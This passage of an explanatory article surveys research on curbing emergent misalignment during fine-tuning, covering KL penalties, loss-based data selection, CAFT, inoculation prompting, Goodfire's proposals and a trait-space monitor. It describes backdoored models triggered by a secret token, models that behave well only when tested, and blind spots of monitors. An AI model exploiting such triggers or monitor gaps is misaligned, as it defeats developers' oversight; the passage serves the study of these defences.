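The KL penalty limited the spread of bad behaviour, but it also slowed learning on the trained subject, as expected, because Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the training examples themselves. A penalty on changes outside medicine, like the one in the earlier example with g and n, would target the unwanted spread more precisely. The KL penalty can also block harmless learning. On algebra problems in which symbols such as plus and minus had swapped meanings, the model reached 30% to 38% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 1% with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely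 knew.

To select the harmless data, Kaczér and colleagues compared how well an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned models predicted each answer. They scored an answer by

(loss of the misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + ε),

where ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5. They chose the answers with the highest scores and left out refusals, which had made models less coherent.

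This selection can be interpreted using Bayes' rule. The loss is the average negative log-probability per token, so a 100-token answer whose loss is 0.01 lower under the aligned model is e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable under that model as under the misaligned one. For a Bayesian learner, such an answer multiplies the odds of good behaviour by that factor. The misaligned models had learned from subjects other than the one being tested, so the researchers did not need to know the particular bad data in advance.

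Even the more general restraints therefore depend on information about good or bad behaviour. A KL penalty is useful only if the original model behaves well, and someone has to decide which conversations count as harmless. After good data is mixed in, a model can also still behave badly when certain contextual cues appear, as the model trained on poisonous fish recipes did.

### Whether training will find a way round

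Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and worked on CAFT, offers a general explanation of when such interventions should work. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he argues that gradient descent might find a way to break any intervention, but that it usually takes the easiest path. An intervention has to be extremely robust if the model can do well only by breaking it. If the intended solution also does well, the intervention only has to be harder to break than the intended solution is to learn.

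Suppose CAFT blocks g, but the model has another general trait, k, that the researchers missed. If k affects behaviour five times as strongly as n, the tendency to give bad advice is 5k + n in medicine and 5k elsewhere. Gradient descent ends at about k = 0.38 and n = 0.08, so the tendency elsewhere is 1.92, almost as bad as without CAFT. If k affects behaviour only a tenth as strongly as n, training ends with n = 1.98 and a tendency elsewhere of 0.02. The researchers can therefore miss general traits that affect behaviour weakly, as long as they block all the strong ones.

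Many safety researchers object that training on a model's internal signals may make those signals unreliable for checking the model later. Nanda replies that how often this happens is an empirical question. He argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no basic reason to allow training on a model's outputs but never on its internals. He adds that interpretability includes many techniques, and making one unreliable need not make the others unreliable. He is more worried about some approaches than others, and wants research to find out which are safe.

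One critic answered that AI companies would adopt a useful technique unless someone had already shown that it did harm, which puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Nanda thinks other researchers could easily run the necessary tests, and considers those tests a high priority. He also expects engineering difficulties to keep such methods out of leading models' training for now, but another commenter estimated that adding a simple one would take a few days. The dispute about engineering has little bearing on inoculation prompting, which changes only the text of the training examples.

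The company Goodfire has a more ambitious plan, which it calls "intentional design". Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability tools to examine what a model would learn from each training example and then select which parts to keep. Goodfire develops and promotes the technology involved, and announced a new round of investment in February 2026, so it has a commercial interest in the plan's success.

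Goodfire gives the example of a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate speech. The company breaks each update into features with labels such as arithmetic or pirate speech. A developer might want to keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate speech, but Goodfire says that removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns to produce pirate speech in another way. Nanda's argument suggests why this can happen even though a similar step worked in one of the CAFT models. A model can fit training examples of insecure code without becoming malicious in general, but it can't reproduce text written in pirate speech without talking like a pirate.

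Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this problem, an approach it describes as "not fighting backprop", but the essay does not explain how they work. Goodfire also reports that an internal detector for hallucinations remained accurate after the company used it to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. To address the worry about later checks, Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. It acknowledges that this solution is still hypothetical, and that tools based on the same assumptions about a model might fail together.

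### How much developers have to foresee

All these methods use information about the unwanted behaviour, whether a direction, a prompt or a set of labels, and that information determines which behaviour they favour. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the same method could remove Spanish and keep capitals or do the reverse. When half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, asking for Spanish in the Spanish half produced a model that answered in French, and inoculating the French half produced one that answered in Spanish. A developer could presumably use inoculation or CAFT to stop a model from learning honesty. The success of these methods is good evidence that an informed choice of bias can improve behaviour, but it isn't evidence for any bias that developers could choose without such information.

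The information can be fairly general, but it has to describe roughly the right kind of problem. The prompt about malice also worked for training on a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos, which few developers would expect to make a model malicious. Tan and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a secret trigger appeared. Mentioning "an unusual token" in the prompt protected the model almost completely, even though the prompt did not name the trigger. Stating only that the model was learning some unusual behaviour was much less effective.

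CAFT requires the least foresight in one respect, because researchers can find a suspicious direction from how fine-tuning changed the model, without having seen any bad behaviour. Casademunt and colleagues hope this will help with models that behave well whenever developers test them. Their experiments did not include such a model, and the method still depends on someone recognising the direction as a problem.

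If nobody foresees or recognises the problem, training will tend towards whichever solution is easiest, and developers can only hope to notice the result. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor to help detect it in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Before fine-tuning, they find directions in a model's activations for seven traits, such as honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. During training, they measure how far the model moves along each direction, and use earlier runs on other datasets to estimate how misaligned it has become.

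The monitor was tested on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and three datasets that had not been used to calibrate it. Across 468 checkpoints, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and raised a false alarm for 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it gave a warning by the time the model's behaviour crossed the danger threshold. Developers could then stop training and run fuller tests.

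The monitor still depends on foresight, because Nghiem and colleagues chose the seven traits in advance, and it could miss a change unrelated to any of them. They also warn that a different architecture or training method may require new calibration. Because the monitor measures movement away from the starting model, a fault already present before fine-tuning would not by itself set off an alarm.
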